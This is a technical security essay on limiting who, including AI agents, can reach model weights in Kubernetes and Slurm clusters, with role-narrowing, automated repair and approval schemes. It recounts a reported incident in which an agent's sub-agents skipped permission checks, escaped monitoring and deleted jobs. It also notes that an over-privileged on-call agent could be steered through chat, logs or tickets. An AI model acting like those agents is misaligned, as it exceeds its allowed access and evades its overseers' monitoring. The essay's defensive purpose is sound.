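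Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Under that standard, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic presents this as a goal for the whole industry and says it can't commit to meeting it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

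A developer can reasonably decide that it isn't ready to defend against its most privileged staff, but it should know how many people and programs that decision covers. An estimate of between 50 and 3,000 is too vague.

### A head count for the example cluster

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model has authorized 20 researchers to copy the weights. The table shows how many identities have a role that meets the test. Each person appears only in the first group that fits. The last column shows the count after four changes to the roles. All the numbers are illustrative.

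| Group | Now | After four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers authorized to copy the weights | 20 | 20 |
| Administrators with root on nodes, including all cluster-admins and Slurm Administrators | 40 | 12 |
| Engineers who can approve what the deployment controller installs | 30 | 6 |
| Suppliers' staff with root or control of the storage | 12 | 12 |
| Engineers who can give instructions to the on-call AI agent | 45 | 0 |
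| Service accounts | 6 | 5 |
| AI agents with their own credentials | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **155** | **56** |

The six service accounts belong to the deployment controller, the monitoring agent, the storage driver, the node repair service, the snapshot agent and the program that backs up the Kubernetes database. Each can reach a full copy of the model weights or a credential that leads to one. None of the accounts appears on a staff list, and several have their credentials stored on every node.

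One of the two AI agents watches the training run and restarts it after failures. It runs as the "training" user, so it can read the checkpoints. Only the authorized researchers can instruct it. The other agent helps the on-call staff by reading alerts and repairing whatever has failed. Somebody gave it cluster-admin so that it would never lack a permission.

The on-call agent adds 46 identities to the count, itself and 45 engineers who have no other route to the weights but can send it requests through the company's chat system. Any of them could ask it to do something that they aren't allowed to do themselves. The agent might refuse a suspicious request, but that depends on its judgement, and a clever request may not look suspicious. People who can write to the logs or tickets that the agent reads might also be able to steer it, so the number of people with a route through the agent could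 be higher than 45.

Agents that use a person's credentials are harder to count. If 30 of the 40 administrators each run up to five coding agents under their own accounts, as many as 150 agents could be working with root or cluster-admin at once. These agents don't increase the number of identities, and everything they do may appear in the audit log as the administrator's work. A careful inventory would list them in a separate column, since an agent can misuse an account while its owner is away.

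*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident of this kind at the company. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of these sub-agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

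The incident had nothing to do with stealing weights, and Anthropic says controls it has since added would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. But copying a file, unlike deleting jobs, leaves nothing missing, so the company might never have noticed if one of those sub-agents had read the weights.

Strict controls designed for people don't transfer well to agents. An agent has no separate laptop to work from, and a hardware login key adds little security if the agent can use it without a person touching it. For most agents, it makes more sense to withhold any credential that meets the test for the highest tier and have a person carry out the few steps that need one.

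The four changes in the table apply this reasoning to programs before they take anything away from people:

1. The on-call agent loses cluster-admin. It can still read alerts and restart jobs, but it can't create or alter pods, open shells or read secrets. This removes the agent and the 45 engineers who can instruct it.
2. The developer splits the deployment controller in two. Only six engineers can approve changes for the controller that manages the serving nodes, and the other controller can't affect those nodes or the storage. This removes 24 engineers.
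3. The monitoring agent exchanges nodes/proxy for narrower permissions, which removes one service account.
4. Twenty-eight administrators who only repair training nodes get root on one such node at a time, and the storage system stops giving those nodes full checkpoints. This removes all 28.

The first three changes cut the total from 155 to 84, and most engineers would hardly notice them. The fourth changes how people work and needs more preparation, because a replacement node must still load its share of a checkpoint when a run restarts. The suppliers' 12 people stay on the list because the developer can't change their roles on its own. It would have to negotiate their access with each supplier, preferably before signing the next contract.

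## Narrowing Kubernetes and Slurm roles without stopping work

Cluster staff often hold cluster-admin or root because somebody once needed it for a single task and nobody revoked it. To find out what access staff need now, an organization can list their tasks in an ordinary week and look for the narrowest permission that covers each one.

| Task | Smallest right in Kubernetes | Smallest right in Slurm | Larger right often granted instead |
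|---|---|---|---|
| Draining a node | Evict pods, read pods and their owners, close nodes to new pods | Operator, to reserve the node for maintenance | cluster-admin, Slurm Administrator |
| Restarting a job | Evict pods in the job's namespace | Coordinator of the job's account, to requeue it | Permission to edit the job |
| Adding copies of a serving program | Update *deployments/scale* in its namespace | Not applicable | The *edit* role |
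| Changing a quota | Update *resourcequotas* in the team's namespace | Coordinator within one account, Operator across accounts | cluster-admin, Slurm Administrator |
| Upgrading a GPU driver | Propose a new version in the repository | Propose a new version in the repository | Root on every node |
| Reading metrics | None for a dashboard; read access to *metrics.k8s.io* for CPU and memory use | None for a dashboard | nodes/proxy |
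| Reading a job's logs | Get *pods/log* in its namespace | Read permission on the output file | A shell in the container |

*Evicting* a pod asks Kubernetes to stop it in an orderly way, after which the controller that manages the pod normally starts a replacement. RBAC lists this right as *create* on *pods/eviction*. It doesn't let anyone create a pod of their own, though the name may alarm a reviewer. Eviction is safer than deletion if the team has limited how many copies of a program can be offline at once, because Kubernetes rejects evictions that would exceed the limit. The on-call AI agent in the example cluster could restart jobs this way.

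Permission to edit a job lets someone replace its program with one that copies the weights. The usual command for restarting a serving program needs this permission because it makes a small change to the program's definition. Eviction restarts the program without changing its definition, so people who only need to restart it can be given permission to evict it instead.

*feat* (Sheogorath, 2024), a change to one administrator's public repository, replaced a program's cluster-admin binding and listed the rights needed to drain a node: creating evictions, reading pods and the objects that own them, and reading and patching nodes. Harrison, who maintained a similar role for a program that reboots nodes, noted that the required rights vary between versions of the drain command, so a role that works today can fail after an upgrade.

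The right to patch nodes is the riskiest of these, because a technician could use it to attract a serving pod to a node where they have root. Closing a node to new pods requires changing only one field, but RBAC can't limit a patch to one field. An admission policy can enforce that limit by comparing the old and new versions of the node and rejecting any other change from the operations staff.

Administrators don't have to log in to a node to upgrade its drivers. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes a controller that closes a node to new pods, waits for selected jobs to finish, removes the pods that use GPUs and, if necessary, drains the node. Waiting isn't practical when a training job runs for two months, so the cluster's operator has to plan a stop after a checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a setting that gives each group of drivers its own upgrade policy, so serving nodes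 don't have to follow the training schedule.

The controller takes root away from technicians but concentrates it in whoever can change the GPU driver image. According to Red Hat's *entitlement free deployment of the nvidia gpu operator on openshift*, a privileged pod installs the drivers on every node with a GPU. A changed image can therefore run code as root on all of them. For this reason, the table lets staff propose a driver version but not set it.

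### Replacing cluster-admin

An organization can't make cluster-admin suitable for daily work by trimming it. RBAC permissions are additive, so giving an administrator a second, narrower role removes nothing. Edits to cluster-admin itself don't last, because each time the API server starts, it restores any permissions missing from the built-in roles and any members missing from their default bindings. An annotation turns this off, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, missing defaults can stop a cluster from working.

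Kubernetes doesn't allow an existing binding to point to a different role, so the organization has to write a new role and bind people to it. To keep work going, it should check the new binding before deleting the old one.

The command `kubectl auth reconcile` can apply a file of roles and bindings, but by default it keeps existing permissions and members that are not in the file. A team could delete an engineer from the file, apply it successfully and leave the engineer's access intact. One option removes the extra permissions and another removes the extra members. A dry run shows the changes beforehand.

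Removing permissions from a role doesn't always reduce what its holder can reach. The program in Sheogorath's repository upgrades node software. After the change, it no longer had full control of the cluster, but it could still create jobs in its own namespace, and jobs that upgrade a node normally need root there. Unless an admission policy limits what those jobs contain, whoever controls the program can probably still reach every node. The change was worth making because it removed direct access to other namespaces' secrets, but the program would stay in the highest tier on a cluster that holds valuable weights.

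### What the daily role leaves out

In namespaces where programs use the weights, the daily role should not allow users to create pods, change pod definitions, read secrets or open a shell. It should also exclude attaching, port forwarding and debugging, which give access close to that of a shell. Attaching connects the user to a container's running program, port forwarding opens a private connection to it, and the debugging command can add a new container to a running pod. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* likewise advises customers with sensitive weights to restrict shells in containers, SSH logins and debugging on nodes.

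Draining a node requires permission to read pods, which also exposes any environment variables written directly into the pods' definitions. If a team has put a storage token there, everyone with the daily role can read it. Google Cloud recommends keeping keys and passwords outside the cluster and giving programs short-lived credentials tied to their identity. An operator should search existing pod definitions for tokens before giving many people permission to read pods.

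Engineers will miss shell access most, because many of them diagnose a slow serving program by opening a shell and looking around. Logs and metrics replace part of that, and a test namespace running an open-weight model of similar size lets them reproduce many faults without access to the real weights. They will still need emergency access for faults that occur only in production.

Removing these rights makes the people who write roles more powerful. An administrator who can edit the daily role and holds *escalate* can restore the removed permissions, so changes to roles should go through the same review as changes to the serving programs.

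### Policies on what pods may do

People who still create pods need limits on what the pods contain. Pod Security Standards are the simplest way to set them, and an operator should enforce *Restricted* wherever the workloads allow it. The driver runs in a privileged pod, so its namespace needs an exemption. Anyone who can create pods in an exempt namespace can get root, so very few people should have that permission.

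Admission policies can be more exact than RBAC, which can't inspect an object's contents. Käldström and Hausler's KubeCon talk *Tools and Strategies for Making the Most of Kubernetes Access Control* describes a common pattern in which teams grant too much access through RBAC and then use admission control to refuse part of it. This works for writes but not for reads, because get and list requests never pass through admission control. A policy can stop a cluster-admin from creating a privileged pod or opening a shell in the serving namespace, but not from reading the namespace's secrets.

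This limits the file-based policies that nobody can delete through the API. They can take away much of a cluster-admin's power, but they can't stop a cluster-admin from reading a storage token left in a secret. An operator who wants cluster-admin out of the highest tier also has to move such credentials out of the cluster or put an authorization webhook in front of the API.

The published example policies need work before anyone relies on them. One from Kubernetes rejects privileged containers everywhere except in the system namespace. It checks only the *privileged* setting, so a pod that mounts the node's disk would pass. It also covers only requests that create or update pods, so it misses containers added by the debugging command, which uses a separate subresource. An earlier version in Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the feature's design document, didn't check the containers that run before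 a pod's main program. An operator should test a policy by submitting pods that it ought to reject.

These files also need careful maintenance. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, each API server reads its own copy, and nothing synchronizes the copies. If one of three servers has an old file, it applies the old rules to the requests it receives. A metric shows a fingerprint of the loaded files, so monitoring can raise an alarm when the servers differ. If someone saves an invalid file while a server is running, the server keeps using the previous version, but it won't start again after a restart. A mistake may therefore go unnoticed for weeks, until a routine reboot causes an outage.

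Whoever edits the files now decides what cluster-admins may do. That may be an administrator of the control-plane machines or anyone who can change the configuration tool that copies files to them. On a managed service it is the provider, and customers can use the feature only if the provider offers it. The policies can't be seen through the API, so an auditor needs access to the files. They also don't stop someone who can write to a node's static-pod folder, because the kubelet runs the pods defined there even when admission control rejects them.

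### Other recent Kubernetes features

Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes a constrained form of the *impersonate* permission, on by default since version 1.36. This form requires one permission to act as a given identity and another for each action performed as that identity. It can limit a program on a node to acting as that node, which plain RBAC can't do. A health reporter that previously needed permission to change every node's status can then change only the status of its own node.

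Constrained impersonation is less useful for people. If an engineer needs to drain nodes, it is simpler to give them the drain role than to let them impersonate an account that has it. The old impersonation permission also keeps working, because the API server falls back to it when the new checks fail, so an organization gains nothing until it deletes the old grants. A metric counts the requests that still use those grants, so administrators can see when it is safe to delete them.

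The feature may stay in beta for some time. Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) planned a stable release in version 1.38, which is due on 16 December 2026. On 4 December, Bisi (2026) reported in *Kubernetes Security* that the feature was still in beta and that its tracking issue was labelled "rotten", which marks long inactivity.

User namespaces, which became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, can map a container's root account to an unprivileged account on the node. An attacker who escapes such a container would often gain much less access to the node. Each pod's spec has to enable user namespaces, so an admission policy should require them for workloads that support them.

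A more ambitious change would let an authorization rule depend on an object's contents, which would end the practice of granting too much access and refusing part of it later. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) targets Kubernetes 1.37 for the alpha release. An alpha release is too early to rely on for protecting weights.

### A separate cluster for the weights

Namespaces in one cluster share an API server, a set of nodes and many cluster-wide objects, so one mistaken permission can undo the separation between them. Separate research and serving clusters each have their own API server, database, roles and kubelets, so an administrator of the research cluster has no rights in the serving cluster unless somebody grants them there.

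In the earlier example, a single container escape let 300 researchers reach the weights. If their experiments run on a separate cluster that can't reach the checkpoints, the same flaw gives them root only on machines without the weights. Few other changes cut off so many people's access to the weights at once, and most researchers would notice only a new address for submitting jobs.

The main drawback of separate clusters is reduced flexibility. Idle serving nodes can no longer take research jobs at night, and each cluster needs its own spares. At $3 an hour per GPU, one extra eight-GPU node costs about $210,000 a year. Staff also have to upgrade another control plane. A company with the budget to train a trillion-parameter model can pay for a second cluster, but for a developer with only a few dozen GPUs, dedicated nodes and strict namespaces may be a reasonable compromise.

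Shared services can undo the separation between clusters without anyone noticing. If one deployment controller manages both clusters, the people who approve its research changes may be able to change the serving cluster too. A shared backup account, storage token or administrator group has the same effect. Even when all of these are separate, the people who manage the cloud account or the physical servers can usually give themselves access to any cluster on them, so they belong on the list of people who can reach the weights.

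### Changes through a reviewed repository

Someone still has to change the serving programs. A reviewed repository lets them do this through the deployment controller without holding the necessary rights themselves. In the example cluster, six engineers can approve changes to the serving nodes. If every change needs approval from two of them who didn't write it, one stolen account isn't enough to install a program that copies the weights.

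To enforce the rule, the repository should discard earlier approvals when the author adds something new. Otherwise, the author could get a harmless version approved and then alter it. If an AI agent wrote the change, the person who instructed the agent should count as the author. Changes should also identify container images by a fingerprint of their contents, because a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different program. Google Cloud also recommends allowing only images with a verified signature to run.

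Night-time repairs need a faster route, so the organization could require only one approval to return to a version that two people have already approved. It should limit this to recent versions, because older ones may contain flaws that attackers know about.

Approvers gain power, but people who can switch off the approval rule gain more. A repository administrator who can do that alone meets the test for the highest tier, even without a Kubernetes account. The deployment controller also meets it, because an attacker who takes it over needs no approvals. The controller's role should therefore cover only the namespaces and kinds of object it manages, and it shouldn't be able to change the roles or policies that restrict it.

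### Safer Slurm assignments

Slurm has only a few privilege levels, so narrowing its roles mostly means moving people to lower ones. Team leaders can be Coordinators, and Operator is a sensible default for cluster staff who manage accounts across teams. Perhaps three to five people should be Administrators, which is enough to cover holidays and illness.

Because Operators can appoint other Operators, somebody should check the current Operators against an approved list every week. Researchers also have to keep storage tokens out of their batch scripts, because Operators can read them.

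SchedMD doesn't list draining a node among the rights of Operators, and many sites make technicians Administrators for this reason alone. An Operator can instead reserve the node for maintenance, which keeps ordinary new jobs off it. A site that wants true draining can write a small service that accepts a node's name, checks it and runs only the drain command with an Administrator's rights. Anyone who can edit the service effectively has those rights too. A sudo rule with a wildcard is a poor substitute for the service, because the wildcard may also match extra arguments that change something else.

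Two people should review every change to slurm.conf, the prolog and epilog scripts, and the plugins, because slurmd loads or runs them as root. A configuration tool can then copy the approved files to each node's own disk, where root on another node can't alter them through shared storage. The tool needs root on every node, so its administrators belong in the highest tier with the approvers. An Administrator can still change many settings on the running controller without editing the files. Comparing the running configuration with the repository every day would reveal many of these changes, but not those made and reversed between comparisons.

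The shared authentication key needs the tightest control, and fewer machines should hold it. A workstation that only submits jobs can use a personal login token instead, and backups and system images shouldn't contain the key. Separate Slurm clusters for research and for the main training run should have separate keys, so that root on a research node can't start jobs on the cluster that holds the weights. Separate keys are also easier to replace, because only one cluster has to stop. But anyone with root on a machine that must hold the key can still read it, so narrowing Slurm's roles achieves little while dozens of people have root on the training nodes.

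### Rolling out the new roles

Before removing any rights, the organization should record for at least four weeks which ones people use, because a single week will miss month-end quota changes and awkward failures. The tool audit2rbac can turn Kubernetes' audit log into a draft role, though Käldström and Hausler warn that the draft may also allow requests that were correctly denied. The draft may also include broader rights than people needed, since the log only shows what they did. For example, if an administrator opens a shell to read a log file, the draft role will include shell access. Someone has to check whether a weaker right would have been enough.

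While people have both the new role and cluster-admin, a gap in the new role produces no error because cluster-admin still permits the request. To find these gaps, the organization can create a test identity that has only the new role and use Kubernetes to check whether it could make each kind of request in the log. A few volunteers can then do their ordinary work for two weeks with accounts that have only the new role, keeping a second account in reserve.

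New admission rules can start in a mode that warns users or records violations without blocking requests. After a few weeks without violations, the operator can start enforcing the rules one namespace at a time, beginning with the least important.

Administrators should remove people from the old bindings in small groups. People who never used the extra rights during the trial can go first, and the on-call team can follow once everyone on it has worked at least one shift with the new role. It is best to remove people from the binding itself, because if an administrator instead removes them from a group in the company's login system, their existing tokens may still list that group until they expire.

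Rollback must be prepared in advance because Kubernetes doesn't let people grant rights they lack. If the last cluster-admin deletes their own binding, nobody with an ordinary role can restore it. Before removing the first binding, the organization should prepare and test a change that restores one team's old binding for a fixed period, and have two people approve it. It should also keep a sealed emergency credential in case the repository or deployment controller fails. Leaving the old binding in place as a fallback would be easier, but it wouldn't reduce anyone's access.

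### When a role is too narrow

In four weeks, the example cluster would have about 19 failures on its training nodes, which is enough to judge whether the new role works. If technicians needed emergency access for six of those repairs, the role probably lacks a permission that routine repairs need. Other warning signs are slower repairs and engineers repeatedly asking the same colleague to run a command for them. Shared credentials are the worst sign, because they mean people have stopped reporting the problem.

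Repeated refusals in the audit log help administrators find permissions that a role is missing, but some refusals come from people trying things they shouldn't. The log doesn't distinguish these people from a technician trying to fix a broken node. Refusals that start just after a Kubernetes upgrade are more likely to come from a command that now needs an additional permission.

It is easier to remove too much access from a program than from a person, because a person will complain. A monitoring agent that loses a permission may stop reporting some measurements, and the missing data can be mistaken for low activity. Before narrowing a program's role, the operator should set an alarm for missing data, and afterwards check that every node still reports.

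When a narrowed role blocks necessary work, the fix should add only the missing permission. If draining fails because the new version also has to read another kind of object, the role needs permission to read that kind of object. Under pressure, the quickest fix is to give everyone cluster-admin again, which is how they got it in the first place on many clusters. If cluster-admin is restored this way, it should have an end date and someone responsible for removing it.

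## Repairing nodes without standing root access

Narrowing Kubernetes and Slurm roles doesn't determine who may log in to a broken node as root. Nodes will keep failing, and administrators traditionally log in as root to find out why. An organization can still remove everyone's standing root access if it has another way to do each kind of repair. The table lists the alternatives in order of preference. Staff should use an option only when those above it don't solve the problem.

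| Option | What a person gets | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic drain and replacement | Nothing | A node fails in a familiar way |
| Fixed diagnostic tools | Measurements and selected logs | Automation can't find the cause |
| Root on a wiped node | Root, but no weights | Someone has to investigate further or change hardware |
| Temporary root on a live node, with a second person's approval | Root and, on a serving node, the weights | The fault disappears when the node restarts |
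| Break-glass access | Whatever the emergency credential permits | The normal routes have failed |

### Automatic drain and replacement

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run needed significant manual intervention. The cluster still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training. Meta didn't define "significant", so staff may have made smaller repairs by hand more often.

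Automatic repair follows much the same steps everywhere. A monitoring program detects a fault, the orchestrator stops sending work to the node, and the job restarts on a spare node from its last checkpoint. A repair service then resets, reboots or reinstalls the broken node.

Operators can now use existing tools for much of this. NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview* describes an open-source system for Kubernetes that automatically detects GPU faults, drains the node and starts the repair. In *GPU Fault Detection with NVSentinel on Azure AKS*, Zhang injected a fault, and the system closed the node to new work in about 20 seconds. Cautious operators can start with monitoring alone, then add automatic draining and finally automatic repair, an approach NVIDIA supports. For managed clusters, AWS's *Automatic node recovery and auto-resume* describes a service that reboots or replaces faulty nodes by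 default and resumes their jobs.

According to NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation*, the company's system ends by filing a request for a GPU reset, a reboot, a hardware replacement or help from the cloud provider. The operator should ensure the repair service accepts only a node's name and one of these actions. An attacker who can file requests could then disrupt the cluster but couldn't use them to read the weights.

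Many failures don't require a new node. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster in which restarting the training processes fixed 73 percent of failures. NVIDIA's driver labels many faults with a numbered code that points to a standard fix. Ten of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded had such a code, and software can carry out the recommended first response to all ten.

Automatic retries need a limit. Three of the four successful series on Lablup's cluster worked on the first retry, so a system should stop after two or three failed retries and alert an operator. Lablup found a median downtime of 1.9 hours when automatic retries restored training and 3.3 hours when people did. The comparison covers only four automatic recoveries, and it favors automation because retries fix the easy faults.

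ByteDance goes further and removes suspect machines before anyone knows what is wrong with them. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a job that stopped responding during an evaluation. The system removed all six machines in the suspect group and restarted the job on spares. Several days of background testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPUs. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine as soon as a check failed resolved 33 percent of failures, and retrying resolved 23 percent. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time training.

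This approach requires a pool of idle machines. ByteDance keeps enough to cover failures on 99 percent of days, based on each machine's past failure rate. The example cluster has about 0.63 training-node failures a day, so the same rule gives three spares. It would need more if repairs took longer than a day, or if the operator wanted to remove whole groups as ByteDance does. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on the Aurora supercomputer, where each run starts with extra nodes and relaunches automatically when a node fails or begins to produce invalid numbers.

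A replacement node also needs its share of the model. Giving every training node access to full checkpoints would provide that share, but it would undo one of the most useful restrictions on root. In a method Meta built for speed, replacement GPUs fetch their data directly from other GPUs. A node that recovers this way doesn't need the checkpoint directory, as long as the other nodes send it only its own share. ByteDance's machines keep backups of each other's shares, so someone with root on one node in the example cluster could read about 1.6 percent of the model rather than 0.8 percent. That added exposure is small compared with access to the full checkpoints. After a complete shutdown, someone would still have to restore the job from shared storage.

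### The cost of waiting for approval

Requiring a second person's approval after every interruption would be expensive, even if each approval were quick. If approvals had stopped the whole job for an extra ten minutes at each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions, the delays would have totaled 4,190 minutes, or 5.4 percent of the 54 days. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $3.4 million. Requiring approval only for the three interruptions that needed significant manual work would have added 30 minutes, or 0.04 percent of that time, and cost about $25,000.

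Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that the same run lost about 2.1 percent of its time to saving checkpoints and repeating work after failures. Approval at every interruption would have taken more than twice that time.

Newer figures suggest that people have to step in somewhat more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. Automation handled most of them, but 37 of the 678 came from numerical errors, which often required manual investigation. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and finding the causes took several hours to several days.

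The table applies a ten-minute delay to clusters of different sizes. For Llama 3, the last column uses the three interruptions that Meta reported. For the other clusters, it assumes that 5.5 percent of interruptions need a person, the share caused by numerical errors in the later job.

| Cluster | Interruptions per day | Time lost if all wait for approval | Time lost if only manual repairs wait |
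|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 7.8 | 5.4% | 0.04% |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 9.2 | 6.4% | 0.35% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 56% | 3% |
| Example cluster, 1,024 training GPUs | 0.63 | 0.44% | 0.02% |

At 100,000 GPUs, requiring approval at every interruption is unworkable. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes and up to ten minutes to recover from each, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. If approval took another ten minutes, the next failure would usually arrive before the job had restarted. Even if servers failed only as often as in the 32,000-GPU job, approvals alone would take a fifth of the time. Meta's solution is to run several copies of the model in parallel and stop only the copy with the broken node. That cuts the delay to three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

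The example cluster's developer could easily tolerate such delays. The better reason to automate there is that approvers would see about 230 requests a year, nearly all for routine resets, and would soon stop reading them.

A delay in approving root access stops the job only if the job needs the broken node. Once a spare node has taken over, the approval can wait until morning.

### Diagnostic tools that return measurements

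Engineers often log in to find out which machine is slowing a job or has frozen it. Most of the information they need is unrelated to the weights, so a fixed tool can collect it.

Meta's tool reads records of how the GPUs communicate and works out which GPU the others are waiting for. It checks all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. The records take up less than 1 MB per GPU and are stored in host memory, so the tool doesn't need to read GPU memory. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool on about 1,500 deliberate failures. It identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates.

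ByteDance finds faulty machines by comparing *stack traces*, which list the functions a program is in the middle of running. Healthy machines mostly show the same list, so the faulty ones stand out. An engineer learns very little about the weights from reading stack traces, but a tool that captures them usually needs permission to read the program's memory, so the operator should protect the tool as carefully as root access.

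For hardware faults, a standard test is often enough, and staff can run it without logging in to the node. AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod health-monitoring agent* describes a program that watches for GPU alerts and reboots a node if the number of GPUs is wrong. AWS's *Deep health checks* describes additional stress tests of the processors, memory, disks, GPUs and network. On Slurm, the service first reserves the node for maintenance so that no job can start there. Since April 2026, customers have been able to start these tests themselves through a web console or an API, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports on-demand deep health checks* (2026).

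Numerical errors are the hardest case because the evidence may be in the weights. Meta's engineers traced one error to 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had jumped above ten million. ByteDance tests machines without using the real model. Each machine loads a small reference model with known weights, runs one training step on a fixed input and compares the result bit for bit with the other machines' results. This finds many faulty machines but can miss a fault that appears only under the real workload. In that case, a reviewed program can search the real weights and report only the positions of impossible values.

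An overly flexible diagnostic tool can be used to copy the model. For instance, a log viewer that accepts any file name can also open a weight file. Each tool should accept only a short list of options, and its output should have a size limit. If a tool could return 1 MB per GPU every five seconds, an attacker who hid weights in its output would need about two weeks to copy 2 TB from one serving node. Using 20 serving nodes would reduce that to 17 hours, so the operator should also limit the total output of the whole cluster.

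Apple has built servers that staff can operate only through tools of this kind. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes these servers, which handle AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. They have no remote shell, no interactive debugging and no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has defined and audited in advance can leave a node.

Crash dumps can expose weights or keys despite all these precautions. When a program crashes, Linux can save the program's memory to a file, and when the kernel crashes, it can save the whole machine's memory. NVIDIA's debugging tools can add GPU memory. Many organizations automatically send these files to a shared folder or a supplier's support team. Operators should turn off memory dumps for programs that load the weights and configure kernel dumps to leave out program memory and cached files. Even then, a kernel dump may contain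 disk encryption keys, so very few people should be able to open it. Engineers can often study a dump from the open-weight test model instead.

### Wiping a node before anyone logs in

Some repairs do need root or a pair of hands. If the node holds no weights and can't fetch any, a technician can have both without being able to copy the model. An automated service should prepare the node in this order:

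1. Close the node to new jobs and save the diagnostic results, because a restart will destroy some of the evidence.
2. Stop every program that uses the weights, including any service that keeps them in GPU memory between jobs.
3. Withdraw the node's access to the checkpoints and decryption keys. This has to happen on the storage and key servers, where root on the node can't reverse it.
4. Erase the local disks.
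5. Cut the power for a minute or two, because data in memory can survive a quick restart.
6. Start the node from a maintenance image that contains no storage tokens, cluster credentials or shared Slurm key.
7. Check that the earlier steps worked, then let the technician log in.

Destroying the encryption key of a large disk makes its data unreadable much faster than overwriting the disk. Apple's servers generate a new random key for their data volume at every restart and never save it, so data written to the volume before a restart can't be read afterwards. Destroying the key also protects data on a failed drive that can no longer be overwritten, provided the operator encrypted the drive from the start and never stored the key on it.

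Wiping also matters because outsiders do some of the repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to the 128 training nodes, between three and six would fail each month. A vendor technician who works on a wiped node doesn't need to be on the list of people who can reach the weights.

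Preparing a training node this way rarely delays anyone, because the job has already moved to a spare. A serving node must reload the model when it returns, but that takes only minutes. Tests take longer, and AWS's *Suggested resilience configurations* allows about two hours for the full checks on a replacement node, which is another reason to keep spares.

### Temporary root with a second approver

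Some faults vanish when the node restarts, and a few appear only while the real model is running. To diagnose them, an engineer may need root on a live node. Root on a serving node exposes the whole model, so nobody should be able to get that access alone.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a control that grants employees temporary access to model weights. When requesting access, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization. The access expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account therefore still needs someone else to approve the request. Anthropic presents this as a practice borrowed from other security-conscious organizations.

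The control applies to employees "needing access to model weights". Someone tracing a network fault doesn't need the weights but may be able to read them anyway. The same gap between authorized and effective access caused the dispute over Anthropic's definition of an insider. A company that adopts the control should require it for root on any node that holds weights, whatever the task.

Google takes a more restrictive approach, developed partly to prevent accidents. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) set out a rule that every change to Google's live systems must come from automation, pass a software check first or use an audited emergency route. They estimated from a sample of incident reports that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it was meant to cover. The savings were much larger than the cost of adopting it. This is Google's own estimate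 and concerns reliability rather than theft, but it suggests that such controls can pay for themselves even if nobody tries to steal a model.

In Google's system, engineers send commands to a *safe proxy*, a program that runs them on the engineers' behalf. The proxy can require another person's approval, and it records who did what, when and why. It also limits how much the engineer can do and how quickly. For most repairs, this is safer than temporary root, because the approver allows one command rather than having to trust everything the engineer does in a root session.

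A safe proxy also suits AI agents, which can propose a repair without having permission to carry it out. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that choose how to respond to an incident and a separate system that carries out their decisions within safety limits.

When a proxy isn't enough, the approval should cover one node for a fixed period, perhaps an hour. An hour is almost long enough to send out a compressed copy of the model on a 1-gigabit outbound line, so outbound traffic needs a strict limit too. A stolen storage token could outlast the session, so the storage system should cancel the node's tokens when the session ends.

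Changes made with temporary root access can remain after the access ends. An engineer might add a login key for next time, or an attacker might install a program that starts whenever the node does. Both remain when the login certificate expires, and a session that is already open may stay open. The access system should end the session, then wipe the node and reinstall it from an approved image before it receives weights or keys again. Firmware changes can survive reinstallation, and detecting them requires hardware evidence of what software the machine is running.

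Approvers are the weakest part of this arrangement, because they often know the requester and want to get back to work. They need to see which node the engineer wants, whether it holds weights, what the engineer has already tried and which commands the engineer plans to run next. The security team can also send an occasional test request that should be refused, such as one for root on a healthy node. If people approve it, or if most decisions take five seconds, approvers aren't reading the requests carefully. The best remedy is usually to build tools for routine requests, so that fewer need approval.

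In the example cluster, 12 administrators still had root or equivalent rights after the earlier changes. If they also give up those standing rights, they no longer meet the criteria for the highest tier.

### Break-glass access

Every approval system fails eventually, and the worst time for it to fail is during an outage of the cluster it protects. In June 2019, Google's maintenance software shut down part of its network control system by mistake. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, the tools engineers needed for diagnosis then had to compete for capacity on the congested network. An approval system should therefore run outside the cluster, with its own login system and network connection.

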